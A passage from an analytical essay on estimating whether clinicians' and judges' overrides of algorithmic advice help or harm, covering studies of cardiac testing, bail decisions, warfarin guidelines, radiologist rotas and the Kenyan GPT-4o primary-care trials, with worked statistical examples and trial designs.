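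The untested patients are harder to judge. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. If the algorithm's predictions for the rest were right, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible because doctors often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which the algorithm lacked. When the researchers added the tracings for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. A comparison based on the algorithm's predictions alone would therefore have counted much of the doctors' good judgement as error.

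The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart damage confirmed by a blood test among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Doctors' own decision rules call for considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so most decisions not to test were sound. Among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 8.3%, far above the threshold, though this group included only about 500 visits.

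A doctor may also recognise the danger but decide against testing because the patient is too frail for treatment. She would normally still order an ECG, since it is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs. Yet 27% of patients in the highest-risk quarter had no ECG, and 4.3% of these patients later had an adverse event. That is below the 7.5% rate for the whole quarter, so some of the decisions not to test were probably informed, but in many cases the doctors seem to have missed the risk altogether.

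Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62% of tests were wasteful, and that the number of untested patients who should have been tested equaled 61% of the number tested. Dropping the wasteful tests and adding the missing ones would leave the total almost unchanged, so a hospital that tracked only how many tests its doctors ordered would have missed both problems.

### Shifts that test more

An adverse event shows that a patient was in danger, but not that a test would have helped. To study whether testing helps, the researchers used differences between the hospital's triage shifts. The staff a patient meets depend on when she arrives, and they can respond differently to the same symptoms. For example, one nurse might tell the doctor that a man with chest pain is sweating, while another might attribute the sweat to humid weather.

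The data did not identify the nurses, so for each patient, the researchers measured how often doctors tested the other patients who arrived during the same shift. They then compared shifts at the same hour and on the same day of the week. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors, although predicted risk was very slightly higher on high-testing shifts.

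Patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better on average, but those with a high predicted risk had fewer heart attacks and deaths over the following year. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the highest-testing quarter of shifts would cut their one-year mortality by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%.

That estimate looks too large. According to the published figures, a patient's chance of being tested ranged from 5.8% on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts to 32.3% on the highest, so the move would add at most 27 tests per 100 patients. Averting 2.5 deaths with 27 tests would mean averting more than nine deaths per 100 tests, in a group where fewer than eight in 100 would have died. If prompt treatment cuts mortality by a quarter, as the researchers assume elsewhere, about 38 of every 100 extra patients tested would have had to be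 on course to die within the year. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the extra tests may have gone to patients in exceptional danger. The staff who prompted more tests may also have been more alert in general and saved lives in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue against this last explanation on the grounds that only high-risk patients benefited, but an alert nurse would also help the sickest patients most.

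The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom doctors would not have tested on any shift, because variation between shifts can only show what happens to patients whose treatment depends on the shift.

### Bail judges and a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant, so any departure from the recommendation was an override. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

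Some judges override because they are stricter than the algorithm's designers, and others because they disagree about which defendants are dangerous. To isolate the second kind of disagreement, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

**effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.**

Misconduct here means that a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero.

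Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 (17.5%) commit misconduct. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge and algorithm both release** | 70 | 9 |
| **Only the judge releases** | 10 | 5 |
| **Only the algorithm releases** | 10 | Unknown, because the judge jailed them |
| **Neither releases** | 10 | Not needed |

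The algorithm's total is nine plus the unknown number, which can be from zero to ten, so its misconduct rate is between 11% and 24%. The judge's rate of 17.5% could be better or worse than the algorithm's.

The rota gives every judge a similar mix of defendants, so the 80 lowest-scoring out of every 100 are equally risky whichever judge they face. Other judges' results can therefore be used to estimate how much misconduct there would be if all 80 were released. Suppose one colleague releases 80% of these low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90% of them, with 13% misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is about 11 cases of misconduct among the 80. The judge had 14 cases, so her discretion added about three. She detained ten low-scoring defendants who would have accounted for about two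 cases, and released ten higher-scoring defendants who accounted for five.

In the real data, the line has to be extended only a little because many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation at a range of risk scores so that they could match each judge's release rate. They then corrected for luck, which will make some judges look good or bad when each has about 600 cases.

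An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the margin of error is wide. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released.

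The result depends heavily on the rota. Without it, and with no assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The result depends less on the straight-line extrapolation. If the line is extended only as far as the most lenient judge, and everything beyond that point is assumed to favor the judges as much as possible, at least 87% still do worse than the algorithm.

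The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and years of experience did not predict skill either. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better 10% reliably. A hospital with similar data could learn whether overrides help or harm patients across a department long before it could fairly assess an individual doctor.

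Unlike these judges, the judge in Dane County improved on the recommendations by overriding them. Different algorithms and different judges can produce opposite results, so neither finding carries over to doctors. The method may carry over, but the judges' measure leaves out any harm from strictness itself, which the override effect includes. A radiologist who ranks scans perfectly but demands too much certainty before reporting a clot would score zero by the judges' measure, yet her patients could still die of clots she had dismissed.

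### Departures from a stroke guideline

Randomised trials can also help estimate the outcome that nobody observed. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studied nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system and 113,000 of their patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The blood thinner warfarin prevents about two thirds of those strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Guidelines recommend using the CHADS2 score to decide which patients should receive it. The score gives points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over, diabetes and a previous stroke.

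The researchers searched doctors' notes for the first mention of the score. Even after that first mention, doctors departed from the recommendation in more than 40% of cases. These departures are close to overrides, but strictly they are disagreements, because a doctor who knew about the score may not have calculated it for each patient.

Doctors had plenty of room to improve on the guideline. Abaluck and colleagues used data from eight trials to estimate how much warfarin would help patients with different characteristics, and the CHADS2 score accounted for only a quarter of the variation in its effect on strokes. Suppose two patients have the same score, but treatment prevents four strokes a year in every 100 patients like the first and only one in every 100 like the second. A doctor who departs from the guideline for good reasons will treat the first patient more often. The researchers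 found that doctors chose patients only slightly better than a random draw would have.

Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 13% more strokes with no more bleeding. Choosing patients by the number of strokes prevented for each bleed caused would have prevented 47% more. Doctors fell short partly because they avoided treating older patients, although the trade-off between strokes and bleeds hardly changed with age.

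This approach avoids comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but it assumes that warfarin works in veterans as it did in the trials and that doctors were not acting on anything relevant that the trials failed to measure. Abaluck and colleagues added data on patients' risk of falls and likelihood of taking their pills, and these explained very little of the doctors' choices. A doctor may still know about a patient's drinking or fear of bleeding without recording it. The guideline can also be wrong. A revised score from 2010 gave vascular disease too much weight and was worse for selecting patients than the original, so a doctor who ignored the revision would sometimes have been right.

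### Radiologists on a rota

A hospital could use its rota to estimate whether rejecting an AI's clot flags harms patients. Suppose Dr Reed rejects few flags, Dr Shaw rejects many, and the rota assigns each of them 1,000 flagged scans from similar patients.

| | Flags rejected | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Dr Reed** | 100 (10%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| **Dr Shaw** | 300 (30%) | 56 (5.6%) |

Shaw's patients had 200 more rejections and six more deaths. If the rejections caused the deaths, then

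**effect per extra override = (0.056 − 0.050) / (0.30 − 0.10) = +0.03,**

or three extra deaths for every 100 extra rejections. Economists call the assignment to Reed or Shaw an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The calculation never compares patients whose flags were rejected with patients whose flags were accepted, so confounding by severity does not arise.

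The override effect of +0.03 applies only to the 200 flags that Shaw would reject and Reed would accept, not to all rejected flags. The flags that both would reject cancel out, and those probably include the most obvious false alarms, where overriding does the most good. The estimate would help a hospital decide whether to discourage borderline rejections, but it would not show whether rejections as a whole help patients.

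It also rests on three assumptions. One is that Reed and Shaw have similar patients, which a rota does not guarantee. A chest specialist may pick the hardest scans from the queue, and night patients differ from day patients. In the lung-clot data, emergency patients accounted for 83% of night scans and 77% of day scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 60 patient characteristics and 37 categories of existing illness, partly to test whether assignment was close to random. They expect it to be closest to random in the emergency department. A hospital should at least compare radiologists at the same site and on the same kind of shift.

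The calculation also assumes that the choice of radiologist affects deaths only through rejected flags. If Shaw is also slower to report, or overlooks pneumonia, her patients may die for reasons unrelated to the AI. The hospital could check this by comparing deaths among patients whose scans the AI did not flag. If Shaw's patients die more often in that group too, the extra deaths among her flagged patients may have little to do with rejected flags.

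### When skill differs

The last assumption, which economists call *monotonicity*, is that Shaw would reject every flag that Reed rejects and some others. This is plausible if the two see the same things in a scan and Shaw simply demands more evidence of a clot, but it fails if one of them is better at reading scans.

Suppose each of them now reads 1,000 flagged scans, of which 850 show real clots and 150 are false alarms. Reed is good at telling the two apart, but Shaw is not, and she accepts most flags because she fears missing a clot. As before, suppose every 100 missed clots cause 20 extra deaths and treating a false alarm causes none.

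| | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | All rejections | Extra deaths | True effect per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Reed** | 120 | 10 | 130 | 2 | +0.015 |
| **Dr Shaw** | 50 | 30 | 80 | 6 | +0.075 |

Reed rejects 50 more flags than Shaw, and four fewer of his patients die. The formula gives (2 − 6)/(130 − 80), or −0.08, which would mean that every 100 extra rejections save eight lives. But in this example no rejection saves anyone. The benefit comes from Reed's better eyesight, and the formula wrongly includes it in the effect of overriding. If a hospital encouraged Shaw to reject more flags, more patients would probably die.

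Real radiologists differ in skill as well as caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, using more than four million potential cases, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, as Chan reports in *Selection with Skills*. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. The researchers' explanation is that less skilled radiologists know they are more likely to miss something and compensate by diagnosing more freely. Differences in skill could account for 39% of the variation in diagnoses, and Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring them can make studies of this design "highly misleading".

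Clinicians with equally low skill can override AI at different rates. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024) presents a model in which doctors who are less able to tell patients apart rely more on what they believe suits the average patient. By that logic, a weak radiologist who thinks the AI is usually right will accept nearly every flag, while an equally weak one who thinks most flags are false alarms will reject most of them.

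The method used for the bail judges doesn't require them to be equally skilled, and a hospital could adapt it to decisions about testing. Suppose an AI ranks emergency patients by their risk of a lung clot, and a doctor who sees the ranking scans 200 of her 1,000 patients and finds 30 clots. Some of her colleagues scan nearly everyone in the AI's top 200 and find about 40. If the rota gives them all similar patients, she missed about ten clots by departing from the ranking, with the same number of scans. If no colleagues followed the ranking that closely, the hospital would have to extrapolate from doctors who scan fewer of the top 200, and the estimate would depend on the shape of the line it fitted.

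Doctors also have more than one aim. The law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers knew what to score. A doctor may skip a scan because the contrast dye could damage a patient's kidneys, or because the patient is dying of something else and does not want the scan. A study that scores doctors only on clots found would count both decisions as mistakes.

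### Clinical studies so far

No clinical study appears to have used the assignment of patients to clinicians to estimate the effect of overrides. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have announced the closest attempt. They plan to use the staggered rollout of the lung-clot software and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how AI assistance affects radiologists' skill, their balance between missed clots and false alarms, and their patients' health. To measure the effect of overriding the AI, rather than of having it, they would also have to compare radiologists who reject its flags at different rates, while allowing for differences in skill.

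A hospital may not have enough scans to do this with deaths as the outcome. It would need more than 20,000 flagged scans each from Reed and Shaw to have an 80% chance of detecting the original difference in their death rates, 5.0% against 5.6%. The software in the lung-clot study flagged about 5,700 scans across all eight sites. A more frequent outcome, such as a clot confirmed by a second reading of the original scan, would require far fewer scans.

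## Randomised trials and what they can say about overrides

A rota only approximates random assignment. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which clinicians or patients get the AI, so the two groups differ only by chance. But clinicians who have the AI still choose when to override it. Severity can therefore still confound a comparison, within the AI arm, of patients whose clinicians overrode the AI with patients whose clinicians followed it. The 854 heart patients that Mahdavi and colleagues analysed all came from the AI arm of a randomised trial, so the randomisation did not make those with a disagreement comparable to the rest.

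Comparing the two arms avoids this problem but leaves most overrides out of the calculation. Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients, and the AI would recommend a certain drug for 300 of them.

| Patients for whom the AI recommends the drug | Without the AI | With the AI | Contribution to the trial's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150 whose doctor favours the drug anyway** | Drug | Drug | None |
| **50 whose doctor changes her mind after seeing the advice** | No drug | Drug | The drug's effect on these 50 |
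| **100 whose doctor overrides the AI** | No drug | No drug | None |

The 100 overridden patients get the same treatment in both arms, so the trial's result would be the same whether the drug would have saved all of them or killed all of them. In the earlier notation, where D₁ is the decision a clinician makes with the AI and D₀ the one she makes without it, the trial measures the average of Y(D₁) − Y(D₀) over all patients. The override effect is the average of Y(D₁) − Y(A) over the overridden patients. When a clinician overrides by sticking to her own plan, D₁ equals D₀, so Y(D₁) − Y(D₀) is zero whatever the value of Y(D₁) − Y(A). An override affects the trial's result only if the advice changed her plan in some other way, as with the advice adaptation in the sepsis experiment.

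### The Kenyan primary-care trial

The most informative trial on this subject is reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It took place in the same network of 16 Kenyan clinics as the team's earlier safety review. In the version tested, clinical officers no longer had to press a button to get GPT-4o's comments, which appeared automatically as they wrote their notes. Each comment was marked green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones.

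The researchers randomly gave the AI to 52 of 103 clinical officers, and the other 51 used the same record system without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learns something from the AI's comments on one patient may apply it to the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which arm a patient was in.

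Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, this means roughly a 23% lower risk with the AI after adjustment, though the interval also includes a slightly higher risk.

The AI arm had more failures but a lower adjusted risk, probably because the arms had different mixes of clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this imbalance can reverse a result.

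| | Failures without the AI | Failures with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| **Both clinics** | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) |

The AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic with more failures. The adjusted figure is therefore the one to use, although it relies on a statistical model to correct an imbalance that randomising separately within each clinic would have largely prevented. The researchers add that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it appears because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

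The modelled difference with the AI was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether the AI made a difference (14 patients with it and 17 without). But when reviewers read the notes of 2,000 visits, the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

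### A thousand red alerts

The researchers also had the expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 23.2% of the advice, and the panel judged 71.6% of these overrides unjustified.

The last figure covers decisions to follow the advice as well as overrides, so it is not the share of overrides that were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues published a flow diagram that can be used to separate the two. The counts below come from matching its flows to the published totals.

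| | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice definitely or mostly safe** | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| **Advice neutral** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| **Advice unsafe** | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All advice** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| **Decision judged justified** | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| **Decision judged unjustified** | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

In more than two thirds of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician had partly followed the advice. Only 214 were outright overrides. But the panel judged 92% of the 232 overrides unjustified, so its view of overriding was even harsher than the headline figure suggests.

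The table also suggests that the panel reached that view by asking only whether the advice was good. Clinicians fully followed 180 pieces of safe advice, six neutral pieces and nine unsafe ones, and the panel judged 180 decisions to follow fully as justified and 15 as unjustified. But overriding good advice does harm only if what the clinician did instead was worse. An officer who prescribes one suitable antibiotic when the AI suggests another has overridden safe advice without hurting anyone.

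Clinicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They overrode 17 of the 42 unsafe pieces of advice (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). In the safety review of the older version, they had appeared more willing to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The two reviews sorted the advice differently, and only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe in the newer one, but the newer figures don't support the idea that these clinicians systematically reject the advice they should follow.

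### Visits that ended in red

Unlike the trial, an earlier study in the same network recorded what clinicians did when the AI was running but they couldn't see it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. About half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had the AI. For the others it ran in "shadow mode", logging its alerts without showing them. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

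When a red alert appeared, the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could leave the plan unchanged. If she changed something, the AI checked again. The clinics called a visit "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so the alerts were making little difference. The clinics then made the software more reliable, coached their staff, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% with the AI and stayed at 40% without it.

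The 40% figure shows how often clinicians would have gone against the AI anyway, rather than how often they overrode it, because nobody saw those alerts. The clinics needed it for comparison, since a 20% rate alone could have meant that the alerts had changed nothing. The comparison showed that the alerts and the coaching together had roughly halved the number of unresolved warnings. Part of the fall came from visits that never turned red. The share that started red dropped from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the AI, which suggests they had learned to avoid some of the mistakes it flagged.

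Leaving an alert red was often, but not always, a mistake. Physicians who did not know about the AI found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits left red for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those left green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. These reviewers agreed poorly with each other (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29), so some of the errors found in green visits, and some of the red visits judged free of error, may be noise. One clinician complained that the AI marked her red for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything, and overriding that alert was presumably right.

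The rate is also easy to improve without improving care. An officer can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a missing detail to the notes, and clinicians had a reason to do so once the clinics began ranking them by this rate.

The clinics received 12 patient-safety reports during the study. In three reports from each group, following an alert might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI repeatedly advised reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The alerts were unreliable at that stage and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, so this death can't be counted as the result of an override.

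### Why reviewers and outcomes disagree

In both Kenyan studies, reviewers gave better ratings when clinicians had the AI, but patient outcomes did not clearly change. In the earlier study, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a follow-up call about a week later, 3.8% of their patients said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40% of patients answered the call. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the later trial's favourable finding.

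One explanation is that most patients recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose that leaving a red alert unresolved raises the risk of treatment failure by one percentage point, which is a lot when the usual risk is 2%. The AI reduced the number of visits with unresolved alerts by about 20 in every 100, so it would lower the risk of failure by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points, or two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's range, from 13 fewer failures to one more, includes that effect, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect ten fewer. So even if reviewers were right about most of the alerts, the trial would probably have missed the benefit.

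Another possibility is that the AI improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians in the earlier study wrote longer notes when they had the AI, and reviewers saw only the notes. The trial partly tested this because it also counted specific actions. Clinicians with the AI gave feverish patients correct antibiotic treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 46% for clinicians without it. Clinicians with the AI also diagnosed and treated high blood pressure no more often than those without it. These results give some support to the idea, although the groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics is slight evidence against it, since it fell by 15 cents per patient from a base of $3.85.

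The outcome may also mislead. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had received the medicine they wanted. If the AI persuades a clinician to withhold an unnecessary antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may come back, and a return visit can count as treatment failure. This probably mattered little in the trial, because clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with fever when they had the AI and 79% when they didn't.

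Fourteen days is too short to see the harm from untreated high blood pressure or diabetes. But since the AI did not measurably increase treatment for either, longer follow-up seems unlikely to reveal a large benefit. The small number of treatment failures is enough to explain the gap between reviewers' judgments and patients' outcomes. The evidence that the AI mainly improved the notes is suggestive at best. The trial did not test whether the 232 overrides harmed anyone, because it had no comparison group of similar patients whose clinicians had to follow the advice.

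### Showing the advice at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a framework that extracts more information from a trial of access by analysing decisions and outcomes together. They designed it for bail hearings, but it also applies to a doctor who either treats patients or sends them home. She can err by sending home someone who then comes to harm, or by treating someone who would have been fine without treatment. The hospital observes only the first kind of error.

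Suppose the hospital shows her the AI's advice for a random half of her patients.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent home and came to harm** | 40 | 30 |
| **Sent home and stayed well** | 760 | 750 |
| **Treated** | 200 | 220 |
| **All patients** | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody knows how many of the treated patients needed treatment. But because the hospital split the patients at random, about the same number in each column would have stayed well at home. Call it W. The doctor then treated W − 760 patients needlessly without the advice and W − 750 with it. The second number is ten higher whatever W is. In general,

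**change in errors = (harmed at home, shown − harmed at home, hidden) + ℓ × (well at home, hidden − well at home, shown),**

where ℓ is how bad a needless treatment is compared with a missed patient. Here the change is −10 + 10ℓ. If the two errors are equally bad, the advice makes no difference. If missing a patient is five times as bad, ℓ is 0.2 and the advice is worth eight missed patients per 1,000.

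This requires no information about why the doctor overrides, which is a great advantage over statistical adjustment. But it does require that the hospital chooses at random, that one patient's advice does not affect decisions about another, and that the advice affects patients only through the doctor's decision. The last two conditions could easily fail. The lung-clot software moves flagged scans up the queue, so a patient can benefit from a faster reading even if the radiologist's report is the same. The Kenyan clinicians seem to have carried lessons from one visit to the next.

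Switching the advice on and off case by case is feasible. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, a hospital that already used software to measure lung damage hid the software's output for a random half of scans and showed the radiologists a disclaimer instead.

#### Correcting for baseline disagreement

In the Wisconsin bail trial, 1,891 first-arrest cases gave the following results.

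| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge released, against a recommendation of cash bail** | 195 | 162 |
| **Judge set cash bail, against a recommendation to release** | 89 | 70 |
| **Judge and recommendation agreed** | 659 | 716 |
| **Disagreement rate** | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge overrode 24.5% of the recommendations she saw, but she would have disagreed with 30.1% without seeing them. Seeing them changed only about 6% of decisions on balance. The rates with and without the recommendations are easy to mix up. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In these counts, the judge matched them 75.5% of the time when she saw them and 70% of the time when she did not.

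Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the judge overrides well by comparing cases with the same recommendation across the two arms. Suppose the algorithm recommends cash bail for 1,000 defendants in each arm. In the arm where the judge doesn't see the recommendation, she releases 570, of whom 430 stay out of trouble. In the arm where she sees it, she releases 480. If she can tell which recommendations to reject, the 90 she no longer releases will be mostly people who would have got into trouble, and the number who stay out of trouble will remain close to 430. If she picks the 90 at random, that number will fall to about 362.

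In the real data, seeing the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was right, either overall or within each kind of recommendation. The researchers conclude that she did not necessarily override correctly. They also found that her overrides improved on the algorithm, which is compatible with this conclusion because her unaided judgement improved on it too.

#### When the treatment can do harm

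The framework scores a decision only by what would have happened without intervention. It counts treating a patient as correct if she would have come to harm untreated, even if the treatment fails or kills her. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to cover the outcomes both with and without intervention. It distinguishes people who are safe either way, those the intervention would protect, those it would harm, and those who come to harm regardless. For blood thinners, the third group would include a patient with a harmless clot and a bleeding ulcer.

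The extension has to assume, as statistical adjustment does, that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. This was plausible in its test case, a second bail trial with 9,855 cases in Utah, because judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files. A radiologist who reads scans remotely is closer to the Utah judges' position than a doctor at a bedside is, since the hospital keeps the images and most of the notes the radiologist sees.

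### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose clinicians override the AI in 10% of visits, 2% of patients come to harm, and following the advice in the overridden visits would have cut harm in those visits from 2% to 1%. A trial could compare letting clinicians choose freely with requiring them to follow the AI, but the requirement would change decisions in only one visit in ten. Across all patients, harm would fall by 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.9%.

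The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 2.0% against 1.9%, the result is about 300,000 patients per arm. (A common shortcut that uses the 2% rate for both terms in the square brackets gives 307,000.)

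If the researchers randomise only the visits in which clinician and AI disagree, they compare rates of 2% and 1%, and the formula gives about 2,300 visits per arm. The difference between the rates is ten times as large as when they randomise all visits, and the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

The saving is smaller in practice because the researchers have to go through many visits to find enough disagreements. If one visit in ten has a disagreement, finding 4,600 of them requires going through 46,000 visits.

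| Share of visits with an override | Patients needed in total, randomising every visit | Visits needed, randomising only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2.4 million | 93,000 |
| **10%** | 600,000 | 46,000 |
| **20%** | 146,000 | 23,000 |

That is still 13 times fewer at a 10% override rate, and researchers have to follow up only the patients whose clinicians disagreed with the AI. The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. The Kenyan researchers also planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, but among all patients. They aimed for 9,000 patients after allowing for dropouts and for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Randomising disagreements within each clinician's caseload would avoid much of the adjustment for those similarities.

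### Randomising at the point of disagreement

The figure of 2,300 assumes that the lottery determines what happens to the patient. In the most direct design, the clinician records her decision, the software detects that it differs from the AI's, and a lottery decides which to carry out. This would estimate the override effect. But no doctor should give a drug she believes will kill the patient because a lottery selected it. She would need the right to withhold any case, and an ethics committee would probably limit the lottery to choices that guidelines leave open, such as two accepted antibiotics. The result would then apply only to disagreements that clinicians were willing to leave to chance, which would exclude many of the overrides that matter most.

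A *random second opinion* is easier to defend. When a clinician overrides the AI, the software sends a random half of the cases to a colleague, who can uphold the override or reverse it. The other half get the care they would have got anyway. The trial directly measures whether second opinions on overrides help patients, which is useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for them. It can also estimate what the reversals achieved:

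**effect of each reversal = difference in harm between the two halves / share of overrides reversed.**

If colleagues reverse 30% of overrides and harm falls from 2.0% to 1.7%, they prevent one harm per 100 reversals on average. This is an instrumental-variable estimate like those based on a rota, except that the hospital does the randomising itself. It likewise assumes that colleagues affect patients only by reversing overrides, and it applies only to the overrides they chose to reverse, which are probably worse than average.

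Detecting the smaller difference, 2.0% against 1.7%, also takes about 32,000 overrides per arm instead of 2,300. The Kenyan clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day and left about 20% of them in red even with the AI, so they might collect enough for both arms in about ten and a half months. They would need around 100 second opinions a day, in a system that relies on clinical officers because it has too few doctors. A hospital could reduce the load by including only the most serious alerts, which would probably also have a higher rate of harm.

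Researchers could also vary the strength of the prompt. In the Kenyan software, a red alert interrupts the clinician, while a yellow one shows a bell that she may ignore. For alerts on the border between the two, the software could choose the colour at random. Suppose clinicians follow the advice in an extra 20% of cases when interrupted, and following it cuts their patients' risk of harm by one percentage point. Harm would fall by 0.2 percentage points, and the trial would need about 73,000 alerts per arm to detect this. Randomising the colour costs almost nothing per case and leaves every decision with the clinician. However, the result would apply only to borderline alerts and to clinicians whom a pop-up can sway, and clinicians who see too many pop-ups may start to click without reading. It would also be wrong to downgrade a clearly urgent alert for the experiment.

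A breast screening programme could address selective outcomes directly by recalling a random tenth of the women whose AI flags its readers dismissed. In the London study, which had 2,400 dismissed flags, that would mean recalling 240 women, about nine of whom would otherwise go on to have a cancer diagnosis. The extra tests would show how many of those cancers doctors could already find. About 230 women without cancer would also be recalled, so the programme would have to ask for consent and explain that its own readers saw no reason to worry.

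Another approach is to randomise who does the overriding. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, proposes randomly assigning advisers to the students in a trial's AI arm to separate the effect of the advisers' judgement from that of the tool. A hospital could do the same with its radiologists. This would remove the doubt about whether its rota is really random, but differences in skill between radiologists would still be a problem.

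Trial designs that randomise after a disagreement work only if the clinician commits to a view before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with written cases, randomly assigned 70 physicians to get the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Six physicians, all in the group meant to form their own opinion first, departed from the procedure in at least one case. Some gave the AI only the case description and not their own answers. On a busy ward, the software would have to save the clinician's decision before showing the AI's advice, and randomise only if the two still differed after the clinician had read it.

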